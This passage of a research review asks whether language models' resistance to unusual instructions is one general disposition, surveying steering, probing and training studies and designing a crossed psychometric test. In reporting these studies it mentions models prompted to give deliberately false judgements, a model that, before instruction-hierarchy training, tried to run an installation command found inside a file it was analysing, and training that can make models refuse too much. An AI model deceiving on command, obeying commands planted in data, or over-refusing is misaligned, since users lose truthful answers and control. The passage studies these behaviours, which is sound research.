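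Zeng then tried to make the model obey system messages as readily as it obeyed majorities, by steering it with the average difference between activations on majority-minority prompts and on system-user prompts. Zeng reports that steering instead increased instruction following regardless of who gave the instruction. Random directions had a similar effect at high strength, so the increase can't be attributed to the chosen direction in particular.

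The sample outputs also fit a simpler explanation. The direction seems to push text towards being shorter or more repetitive, which sometimes satisfies one of the two constraints. When the system message asked for fewer than five words about the capital of China and the user asked for at least 30, stronger steering shortened the answer. It also shortened the answer when the constraints were swapped. On a different question, one message asked for the word "like" at least ten times and the other for fewer than two. Strong steering produced 20 uses with the constraints in one order and 339 in the other, mostly by repeating a single phrase. If steering increased compliance in general, its effect would have changed with the instructions. These are only a few examples, so they are poor evidence for a shared control of any kind.

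### Instructions to give a wrong answer

Training a probe to detect resistance requires examples of a model both resisting and following the same kind of non-standard instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina's paired prompts could supply these examples, but their study measured only outputs. None of the studies here trains a probe on whether a model resisted a request for the wrong option or the opposite sentiment and then tests it on a different task.

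*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying a reversed goal across several kinds of material. Models judged whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false. One prompt told the model that it was dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched the truth. The first two columns cover simple statements, and the third covers CounterFact, a more varied set of facts.

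| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to be wrong | Told to be wrong, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 60 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 60 | 57 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 96 | 49 | 50 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 98 | 16 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 36 |

Mistral mostly kept giving true answers under the deceptive prompt, although Long and colleagues write that all the models systematically reversed theirs. Even on negated statements, where Mistral changed most, its judgements matched the truth 61% of the time. The caption is ambiguous, however, and the figures under that prompt could instead show agreement with the reversed answer. Llama-3.1-8B would then be the one that mostly failed to reverse, so the claim about all the models is wrong on either reading. The models fall in the same order in the last two columns, and size doesn't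 explain that order. This is some evidence of a consistent difference between models, but only within a single true-or-false task, and Mistral drops from first to fourth on negated statements.

Long and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B, the two models that reversed their answers most often. The probes accurately predicted the instructed answer under every prompt. But when the instruction is always to reverse the truth, a probe can do this by detecting whether the statement is true and flipping the result, which would work equally well whether the model complied or resisted. The result does suggest that the models still represented the truth when told to give the opposite. The researchers propose that later layers switch the answer, but they didn't test this by intervening.

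A model's default answer can also override information the model has. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to nearly every question in one set of short logic problems, even though a probe could read the correct answer from its activations almost perfectly. The model received no unusual instruction, so this isn't resistance, but a model could similarly register an instruction and still give its usual answer.

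*Semantic Gravity Wells* provides the most direct evidence on this point because it compares the same model's successes and failures. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", without using the natural word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when it had originally given that word a probability below 20%, and in 44% when the probability was at least 80%.

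In the second group of prompts, the forbidden word's average probability without the prohibition was almost the same in failures (0.94) and successes (0.93). With the prohibition, it fell to 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. Part of that gap follows from how the study defines failure. But failures and successes diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, and the model's attention to the words "Do not" was about equal in both. This counts against the simplest version of misreading, in which the model overlooks the prohibition.

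The researcher also copied activations from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, copying the final layer's activations raised the word's probability by 0.38. When the model had used the word anyway, copying activations from the late layers lowered its probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had made the word more likely in those layers. Naming a word can therefore make a model more likely to use it. This problem wouldn't arise when a user asks for twice the answer to a sum. The experiment covers one type of instruction in one model, so it can't show whether the same late layers determine the outcome when the model has to double a number or reverse a label.

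## Whether training on one conflict carries over to others

Training changes a model's parameters, whereas steering changes the model only while it runs, so training is a more practical test of whether resistance on different tasks has a shared cause. A developer can train a model to obey non-standard instructions on one task, such as choosing a wrong option, and then measure its resistance on untrained tasks, such as doubling a sum. If resistance falls on most of the untrained tasks, that would suggest a shared cause, whereas a drop on only a few would suggest separate habits.

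This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the developer controls what changes. A model has the same number of parameters before and after training, so size can't explain a fall in its resistance.

A lack of transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a shortcut, such as switching letters whenever the prompt contains "incorrect", that doesn't affect the cause of its resistance. Training on many different wordings makes such a shortcut less likely.

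### What the test has to rule out

Ordinary training can also change how a model handles conflicts. Camassa and Shiller ran their scripted conversations on OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model followed 43% of fixed-output instructions and 30% of task-based ones when it had seen a single contradictory reply. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raised those figures to 85% and 94%. A final stage of reinforcement learning made no further difference.

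From Camassa and Shiller's description, this appears to have been general post-training rather than practice at resolving conflicts. Both groups of conditions improved, which is consistent with a shared cause, but preference data cover many kinds of request, so the model could also have improved at each one separately. Averaged over all conversation lengths, DPO raised the rates from 4% to 11% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 22% on task-based instructions, but the gains were much smaller in longer conversations.

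A transfer test therefore needs a comparison model that starts from the same parameters and gets equally long training on ordinary instructions. If $R$ is each model's IFFR on a task left out of the training, the effect of the conflict training is

$$T = R_{\text{ordinary}} - R_{\text{conflict}}$$

Suppose the original model resists on 60% of sentiment items, training on wrong-option questions lowers this to 40%, and ordinary training lowers it to 45%. Then only 5 points of the 20-point gain come from the conflict training.

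The developer also has to check that the model doesn't invert answers when nobody asks it to. If every training example requests a wrong option, a model can score perfectly by always choosing a wrong option. IFFR would miss this problem because it counts only the items that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction. If the trained model gets 5 of 100 easy questions right under that instruction, its IFFR depends on those five. The same model might also reverse every sentiment label, which would look like excellent transfer.

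Researchers who train models to put one source of instructions above another have to prevent similar shortcuts. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, warn that a model can learn to refuse too much. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), only half of the user prompts conflict with the system message, and the rest are compatible with it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes matched test prompts that differ only in having compatible text in place of the conflicting text. The equivalent for reversed goals is to mix standard instructions into the training and report standard accuracy on every task.

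None of the studies below trains a model on one reversed goal and tests it on another. The closest ones train models on added constraints, arbitrary labels or conflicts between messages.

### From some constraints to others

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on some output constraints helps it follow others. They used reinforcement learning in which a program checks each response and rewards the model for meeting the constraint. They trained on the 25 constraints in IFEval and 29 additional ones, then tested on IFBench, which has 58 others, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

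An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so the training carried over, but unevenly. Accuracy rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about words and from 45% to 53% on constraints about counting. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the trained model with its starting point and with other methods of training on constraints, so some of the gain could come from further training in general.

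The new constraints were also fairly similar to the training ones. Both sets attach a checkable rule to an ordinary request, and the researchers designed the training constraints to cover basic skills such as copying, counting and formatting. In a separate experiment, even changing the range of numbers in a constraint hurt performance. Models trained on one range and tested on another, for example trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, consistently did worse than models trained on the test range.

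A constraint doesn't change the goal of a task (a recipe with no repeated words is still a recipe), but the training sometimes made the model neglect that goal. When asked to work out the most profitable price for a flower shop's plants and include certain keywords, one trained model just repeated the keywords. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Like a model that inverts answers unasked, the model applied what it had learned in training at the expense of the actual request.

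Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward for answering the request well. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but IFBench accuracy was only 30%. Much of the original transfer may therefore have come from a general shift towards following constraints at the expense of the task. But this run also used different settings, so the extra reward may not explain the whole difference.

Ye and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained six models on MulDimIF's constraints. Accuracy rose by 21 to 52 points on their own test set, which they generated in the same way as the training data, and by 0 to 18 points on IFEval. Some models already scored above 80% on IFEval and had less room to improve, but the gap remains in the share of failures that training removed, which was 58% to 81% on their own test set and 0% to 46% on IFEval. *VerIF* (2025) likewise reports gains on most of IFEval's constraint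 types after training on five types, with larger gains on the types used in training.

Ye and colleagues attribute their gains largely to the attention modules, which had the largest relative parameter changes. In sample prompts, words that stated a constraint also had more influence on the output after training. However, the largest changes may not have caused the improvement. A better test would be to restore the original attention parameters and check whether the gains disappear. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that different instructions share a mechanism, because they could depend on different attention heads, as the weight-patching experiments suggest.

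### From arbitrary labels to reversed ones

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* came closer to testing whether training carries over to reversed labels, and it included the ordinary-training control. The researchers trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on 22 classification datasets, replacing the usual labels with arbitrary numbers, strings of characters or words. A prompt might label positive reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", so the model had to work out what the labels meant from the examples. The researchers then tested the models on six other datasets with the usual two labels swapped.

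The table gives accuracy in per cent, scored against the swapped labels. Guessing gives 50%, and a model that sticks to the usual meanings scores well below that.

| Model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 26.5 | 26.3 | 53.0 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 23.8 | 24.2 | 57.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 20.7 | 19.2 | 54.7 |

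Instruction tuning for the same number of steps changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so the improvement came from the symbol data, not the extra training. But the models trained on that data averaged only slightly above chance. They mostly stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings and did not reliably use the reversed ones.

The kind of symbol used in training made a large difference. In the three smaller models, training only on words raised accuracy on swapped labels by 28 to 33 points, while training only on numbers or only on strings of characters raised it by 5 to 10. Training on words may have transferred best because it involves a similar conflict: arbitrary words, like swapped labels, have meanings that the model must learn to ignore.

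Better learning from examples can't fully explain this pattern. The researchers also tested the models on working out simple list operations, such as removing the last element. In the 62-billion-parameter model with longer pretraining, accuracy on these tasks rose from 55% to 68% after training on numbers and to 69% after training on words. On swapped labels, accuracy was 33% after training on numbers but 60% after training on words. Learning from examples and ignoring a label's usual meaning seem to be partly separate skills.

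Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6% when the prompt contained instructions and ordinary labels, possibly because the model had learned to disregard labels even when their meanings were useful. The larger models improved slightly.

Symbol tuning carried over to new datasets and to a reversal the models had not practised, but in both cases the task was still classification from examples. The prompts showed the reversal through swapped labels and did not ask for the opposite answer, so the results don't show whether symbol tuning would help a model follow a request for a wrong option.

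### From one conflict between messages to another

Most recent work on conflicting instructions trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages take priority over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following a hierarchy, where the model must choose which of two conflicting instructions to follow, from ordinary instruction following, where it must satisfy a given instruction.

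Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simulated conflicts of this kind. Its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. That average combines tests similar to the training data with less similar ones, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was transfer.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more directly. The researchers divided a task into goals, which say what to do, and constraints, which restrict how to do it. Existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, so the researchers built 9,544 examples of such conflicts. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap capitals and small letters in the system message. The correct response is to put the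 user's message inside the tags without following it.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on these examples with DPO, then tested them on four benchmarks covering rules, competing tasks, safety and the use of tools. Their measure compares performance on the higher-priority task with and without a conflicting message:

$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{A_{\text{conflict}}}{A_{\text{reference}}}$$

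A high value means the model kept to the higher-priority task. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks without a conflict and 60% with one, its conflict resistance is 75%. Training raised the average by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma, with gains in all ten test categories. Before training, for example, Qwen tried to run an installation command it found in a file it was supposed to analyse. After training, it summarised the project and asked before installing anything.

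This is the broadest transfer in any of these studies, since the training contained only text-processing instructions in English and the tests included tool use and five other languages. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with equally long ordinary training, but such training seems unlikely to produce a 34-point gain. They also trained models on part of NVIDIA's data, and adding the new examples to it raised conflict resistance by a further 18.0 and 10.5 points. But the combined set was about two and a half times as large, so some of those gains could come from having more data.

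Chen and colleagues checked the training for side effects. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. In a few cases, a trained model did better with a conflict than without one, which they treat as a sign of over-defence. They recommend mixing examples without conflicts into the training data.

The tests cover different subjects from the training, but many of them call for the same rule. Chen and colleagues describe the higher-priority instruction as a function and the lower-priority message as the data it processes. A model that has learned to treat lower-priority messages as data can do the same with a stray command in a document. But a request for a wrong option contains no competing message. The model has to give up its usual answer, which this training may not have taught it to do.

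Qwen3.5-9B is also one of the five models in the three-task experiment. Running the same paired prompts on it before and after the goal–goal training would show whether learning which message to obey also makes a model less likely to fall back on its usual answer.

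## Designing a test that could decide

Retraining a single model, such as Qwen3.5-9B, can show whether two kinds of resistance share a cause inside it, but not whether some models resist more than others across tasks. Testing that requires many models, and tasks that vary the kind of question separately from the kind of instruction. An experimenter could meet both requirements with short questions that a program can score.

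### Every reversal in every task

Farajidizaji and Raina gave each task a single reversal, so their low rates on arithmetic could come from the sums or from the doubling. A crossed design removes this ambiguity by using every kind of reversal in every kind of task. The table gives an example with four tasks and three reversals, and each cell describes what the model has to do.

| Reversal | Science | Sentiment | Arithmetic | Clinical notes |
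|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Pick an incorrect option | Pick an emotion that a review doesn't express | Pick an incorrect total | Pick a symptom the patient didn't report |
| Opposite answer | Call a true statement false | Call a positive review negative | Call the smaller of two totals the larger | Say that a reported fever was absent |
| Twice the answer | Double the number of legs on a spider | Double the number of positive reviews in a list | Double the total | Double the number of symptoms in the note |

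A model has trouble with a kind of instruction if it resists across that whole row, and with a kind of question if it resists down that whole column. The cells in a row share an answer format (one of four letters, one of two labels, or a number), so the score expected from guessing is the same in each.

The format changes from row to row, and its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the reversal. To check for this, the experimenter can also ask for any wrong number on the items in the bottom row. If the 2B Qwen model resists that request on most sums but still doubles them when asked, the doubling rather than the arithmetic would explain its low rate of resistance in the original experiment.

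Twelve cells form 66 pairs, of which 18 share a reversal, 12 share a task, and 36 share neither. A general disposition should produce positive correlations even in those 36 pairs, where a shared task or reversal can't explain them.

### Four instructions for one item

Two instructions per item can't separate resistance from the failures that resemble it, so each item needs four. Take the four-option question about which structure collects urine, where the correct answer is A. The model would see it in four separate conversations, with these instructions:

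- Standard: select the correct option.
- Extra step: report the letter after the correct option's letter, which is B.
- Conflict: select an incorrect option, so B, C and D all comply.
- Conflict with a reason: select an incorrect option, because the user is writing a quiz and needs a wrong answer for pupils to spot.

The extra step requires much the same work as the conflict. The model has to find the correct answer, hold it back and print a different letter. But the new letter still identifies the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to say anything false. The table shows how to interpret five patterns of answers.

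| Standard | Extra step | Conflict | With a reason | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | C | C | The model doesn't know the answer |
| A | A | A | A | It can't do the extra step, or it prints A whatever the instruction |
| A | B | A | C | It misread the conflict, or objected until it had a reason |
| A | B | A | A | Resistance |
| A | B | C | C | Compliance |

When the sequence is A, A, A, A, the experimenter can separately ask which letter comes after A to check whether the model can do the extra step.

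Different wordings of the conflict can help separate the two explanations for the pattern A, B, A, C. One of Farajidizaji and Raina's short wordings is "intentionally select an incorrect option", and their longest spells out the procedure. If the model complies only when the procedure is explicit, it probably misread the shorter instruction. If it gives A under every wording and changes only when it is told about the quiz, it probably resisted giving a wrong answer for no stated purpose.

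An explicit procedure may help the model as well as clarify the request, so the extra-step prompt should have the same structure: determine the correct option, do not report its letter, and report the next letter instead. The two prompts then differ only at the end. Including a reason also makes a prompt longer, so the prompts without one need a harmless sentence of about the same length.

When the correct option is D, the next letter is E. Farajidizaji and Raina's scorer couldn't have recorded that answer because it compared only the letters A to D.

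Any of these patterns can occur by luck on a single item. A model guessing among the four letters would produce A, B, A, A on one item in 256. It would get the standard answer right on one item in four, but both the standard answer and the extra step right on only one in 16, so requiring both removes most lucky guesses.

### Scoring the answers

IFFR scores each model on its own set of questions. A pilot study can avoid this by keeping only items that nearly all the models answer correctly under the standard and extra-step instructions. Every model then gets the same items, and any model that still fails many of them is excluded from that cell.

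Chance needs a smaller correction than subtracting the whole chance floor, because a model that always complies isn't guessing. The experimenter should remove only the default answers that guessing produced:

$$R = D - gG$$

Here $D$ is the share of default answers under the conflicting instruction, $G$ is the share of answers that are guesses, and $g$ is the probability that a guess matches the default. The extra step gives an estimate of $G$. If guesses are spread evenly over four letters, half of them land on the two letters that are neither the correct answer nor the one after it. If those two letters make up 10% of the extra-step answers, the model is guessing about 20% of the time, and a quarter of those guesses match the default. Subtracting those matches lowers a default rate of 60% under the conflict to 55%.

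The same amount of guessing would account for 10 points with two labels and almost none with numbers. The correction assumes the model guesses equally often under both instructions. Shuffling the options helps prevent a preference for one letter from being mistaken for knowledge or resistance.

Models should answer in free text, because a forced choice between letters hides refusals. The scorer can then separately count requested answers, default answers without comment, default answers with an open objection, refusals, and other errors. The main score would count only default answers without comment. If a model refuses half the items in a cell, that score is weak evidence of what the model would do if it didn't refuse, so the refusal rate has to appear beside it.

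### How many models

Extra items make each model's score more precise, but the precision of a correlation between tasks also depends on the number of models. To find an approximate 95% interval, researchers first convert the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models. The multiple-choice and sentiment averages in the three-task experiment correlated at 0.93, which gives a $z$ of 1.66. With five models, the margin is 1.96/√2, or 1.39. Converting the ends of the interval back to correlations gives a range of 0.27 to nearly 1. The table shows the same calculation for two other results.

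| Pair of scores | Models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and sentiment, three-task experiment | 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 to nearly 1 |
| Fixed-output and task-based instructions, scripted conversations | 13 | 0.68 | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers and Question Correction, *Inverse IFEval* preprint | 22 | 0.07 | −0.36 to 0.48 |

The conference version's corrected score changes the last correlation to 0.03, with nearly the same interval. Even with 22 models, a measured correlation close to zero is compatible with a moderately strong underlying relationship.

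Controlling for size and ability widens the intervals slightly, because $n-3$ becomes $n-5$. With 60 models, the interval would run from 0.16 to 0.60 for an adjusted correlation of 0.40, and from −0.26 to 0.26 for a correlation of zero. Narrowing the interval around zero to ±0.1 would take about 390 models.

All these figures assume that the models are independent, but models from one family tend to inherit the same habits. If family accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance on each of two otherwise unrelated tasks, $n$ models in families of $m$ carry about as much information about the correlation as this many independent ones:

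$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho^2}$$

Suppose the 60 models come from 12 families of five, and family accounts for 70% of the variance. They then provide only as much information as about 20 independent models, and the interval around zero widens to roughly ±0.46. Two models from each of 30 families would provide as much information as about 40 independent models, with an interval of ±0.32.

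A good sample would therefore have about 60 models, with no more than two from any family. Finding 30 unrelated families may be difficult, because some companies release models built on another company's base model. The experimenter should group models by base model rather than release name. Several families should include a model of about the same size, so that the effects of size and family can be separated. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so the main analysis would have to use open ones. Reasoning should be off for every model in one analysis and on for every model in another, since turning it on can change how the models rank.

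### Reliability

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains that "reliable" has two meanings that can conflict. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears nearly every time they look for it, while researchers who compare individuals call a test reliable if it ranks those individuals in the same order each time. An effect that is about equally large in everybody is easy to reproduce but useless for ranking people, and an instruction that nearly every model resists is just as useless for ranking models.

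To measure reliability, the experimenter can divide a cell's items and wordings into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Each half is shorter than the full test, so this correlation $r$ understates the full test's reliability. The usual adjustment is $2r/(1+r)$, which turns 0.60 into 0.75. Rerunning identical prompts with greedy decoding wouldn't measure reliability, because the answers would be nearly identical and any test would look reliable.

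Adding wordings is likely to help more than adding items. On Multi-class Sentiment, the 4B Qwen model's resistance had a standard deviation of 24 points across three wordings. If that figure is typical, and the models' true rates in a cell have a standard deviation of 25 points, one wording would give a reliability of about 0.52, three 0.76 and eight 0.90, ignoring noise from the choice of items. With eight wordings, four instructions and 100 items in each of the twelve cells, the test would require 38,400 short answers from each model.

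Low reliability weakens the correlation between two tests, and a formula from the psychologist Charles Spearman estimates what it would be without the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.40 between tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.40/√0.30, or about 0.73. The correction magnifies the uncertainty as well as the apparent strength of the relationship. With 60 independent models and two controls, the interval from 0.16 to 0.60 becomes 0.29 to 1.09, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. More reliable tests are a better solution than a large correction. Hedge and colleagues use corrected values to show how much noise can matter, not for formal inference.

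The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If every cell uses the word "incorrect" and some models handle that word badly, the same error will affect all their scores and look like a general disposition. Each cell therefore needs its own set of wordings.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have faced this problem with children's honesty. In *Studies in Deceit*, Hartshorne and May (1928, reprinted 1975) observed children in various settings that might tempt them to cheat or lie. A child's honesty in one setting poorly predicted the same child's honesty in another, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends largely on the situation.

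Maller, in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, analysed correlations between measures of character with another of Spearman's methods, the tetrad difference. It takes four tests and compares two products of their correlations:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} - r_{13}\,r_{24}$$

If a single factor produces all the correlations among four tests, the difference r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ is zero apart from sampling error. Suppose tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.6, as do tests 3 and 4, and every other pair correlates at 0.1. The difference is then 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35, so one factor can't explain the correlations. The same method could distinguish a general tendency to resist conflicting instructions from two separate clusters, even when all the correlations are positive.

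Research on suppressing habitual responses is closer to the question about models. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Friedman and Miyake (2004) gave 220 adults this task, one that required looking away from a sudden cue, and one that required cancelling a response after a signal to stop. Scores on the three tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.23.

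Noise within the tasks can't explain correlations that low, because the reliabilities ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Spearman's correction raises the highest correlation only from 0.23 to 0.28. Friedman and Miyake attribute the low values to "task impurity", meaning that each score also reflects demands specific to its task, such as naming colours.

They therefore estimated what the three habit tasks had in common and what three tests of ignoring distractions had in common, and these two shared components correlated at 0.67. The individual tasks correlated much more weakly, averaging 0.18 among the habit tasks, 0.14 among the distraction tasks and 0.11 between the two groups. But these averages are consistent with the high figure, because a rough estimate of the correlation between the shared components is 0.11/√(0.18 × 0.14), or about 0.69. A third ability, resisting interference from earlier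 memories, was almost unrelated to the other two, at −0.04 and 0.05.

Miyake (2012) describes this mixture of common and separate abilities as "unity and diversity". Models could show the same mixture.

Hedge and colleagues found that noise mattered more in their data. They tested students twice, three weeks apart, on the Stroop task and on a flanker task, in which a person reports the direction of a central arrow surrounded by arrows that may point the other way. In two groups of students, reliability was 0.60 and 0.66 for the Stroop task and 0.40 and 0.57 for the flanker task. The two tasks correlated at 0.14, or 0.25 after correction for noise. Two tasks that involve withholding a key press correlated at 0.52, or 0.90 after correction. But some other pairs had negative correlations, which the correction made more negative, so removing the noise didn't reveal a single ability behind all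 the tasks.

Later studies differ on what the low correlations mean. *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* reanalysed Hedge and colleagues' data with a statistical model that accounts for variation from trial to trial. It found more evidence against a correlation between the Stroop and flanker tasks than for one, so the abilities they measure may be separate. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023) reaches a less certain conclusion, because the methods may be too weak to locate a correlation even if one exists.

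Rey-Mermet and colleagues (2018) tested 107 young adults, along with a group of older adults, on 11 tasks. They found separate factors for suppressing habits and ignoring distractions, but the factors explained little of people's performance. Rey-Mermet (2022) reanalyzed the young adults' data to ask whether acceptable reliability would solve this problem, for example by using only sufficiently reliable measures.

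Better tests can reduce the noise. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* changed the tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information, and got reliable rankings from fewer than 100 trials per task. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* found that more trials help, but that people may need more than one session before their scores reflect a stable trait. Noise should be easier to reduce with models, because more wordings and items are easy to add. Task impurity would remain, so the crossed design uses each reversal in several tasks.

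### A decision rule fixed in advance

The experimenter should publish the decision rule before running the study, because 66 correlations make it easy to find a few that support either explanation. The analysis would adjust each cell's scores for the logarithm of model size and for ability. A separate set of harder questions with standard instructions would measure ability, since the main items are too easy to show how the models differ in it.

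The main result would be the mean adjusted correlation, corrected for reliability, across the 36 pairs of cells that share neither a task nor a reversal. To get a 95% interval, the experimenter would repeatedly draw whole model families at random, with replacement, and recalculate the mean. Drawing whole families keeps related models from counting as independent evidence.

A reasonable threshold for the mean correlation is 0.2, since a weaker one would be nearly useless for predicting resistance on one task from resistance on another. The table gives the conclusion for each result.

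| Interval for the 36 pairs | Further result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 0.2 | Mean stays above 0.2 without any one task or reversal | General disposition |
| Entirely below 0.2 | Only pairs that share a reversal are above 0.2 | Resistance depends on the kind of instruction |
| Entirely below 0.2 | Only pairs that share a task are above 0.2 | Resistance depends on the kind of question |
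| Entirely below 0.2 | Pairs that share a task or a reversal are also below 0.2 | Resistance is specific to each combination |
| Any other result | | Undecided |

An interval from 0.28 to 0.61 could support a general disposition, one from −0.05 to 0.14 would support a task-specific explanation, and one from 0.08 to 0.41 would support neither. If the mean is above 0.2 before adjusting for size and ability, and the whole interval is below 0.2 afterwards, a common cause explains most of the agreement between tasks.

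Researchers should then repeat the analysis on the prompts that give an innocent reason. If the results support a general disposition only when the prompts give no reason, the models probably share an objection to unexplained requests, or trouble understanding them, rather than a tendency to give the usual answer.

The rule concerns differences between models, so some striking results would support neither explanation. These include high resistance in every cell, a prompt that reduces resistance everywhere, and transfer after training one model.

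The test would also be inconclusive if more than a third of the cells had reliabilities below 0.7, or if nearly all the models complied. Larger models could well comply almost every time, since the 27B Qwen model resisted on only 2% of multiple-choice items. The pilot study should therefore include smaller models and wordings that produce intermediate rates of resistance, and the experimenter should choose the final wordings before calculating any correlations.
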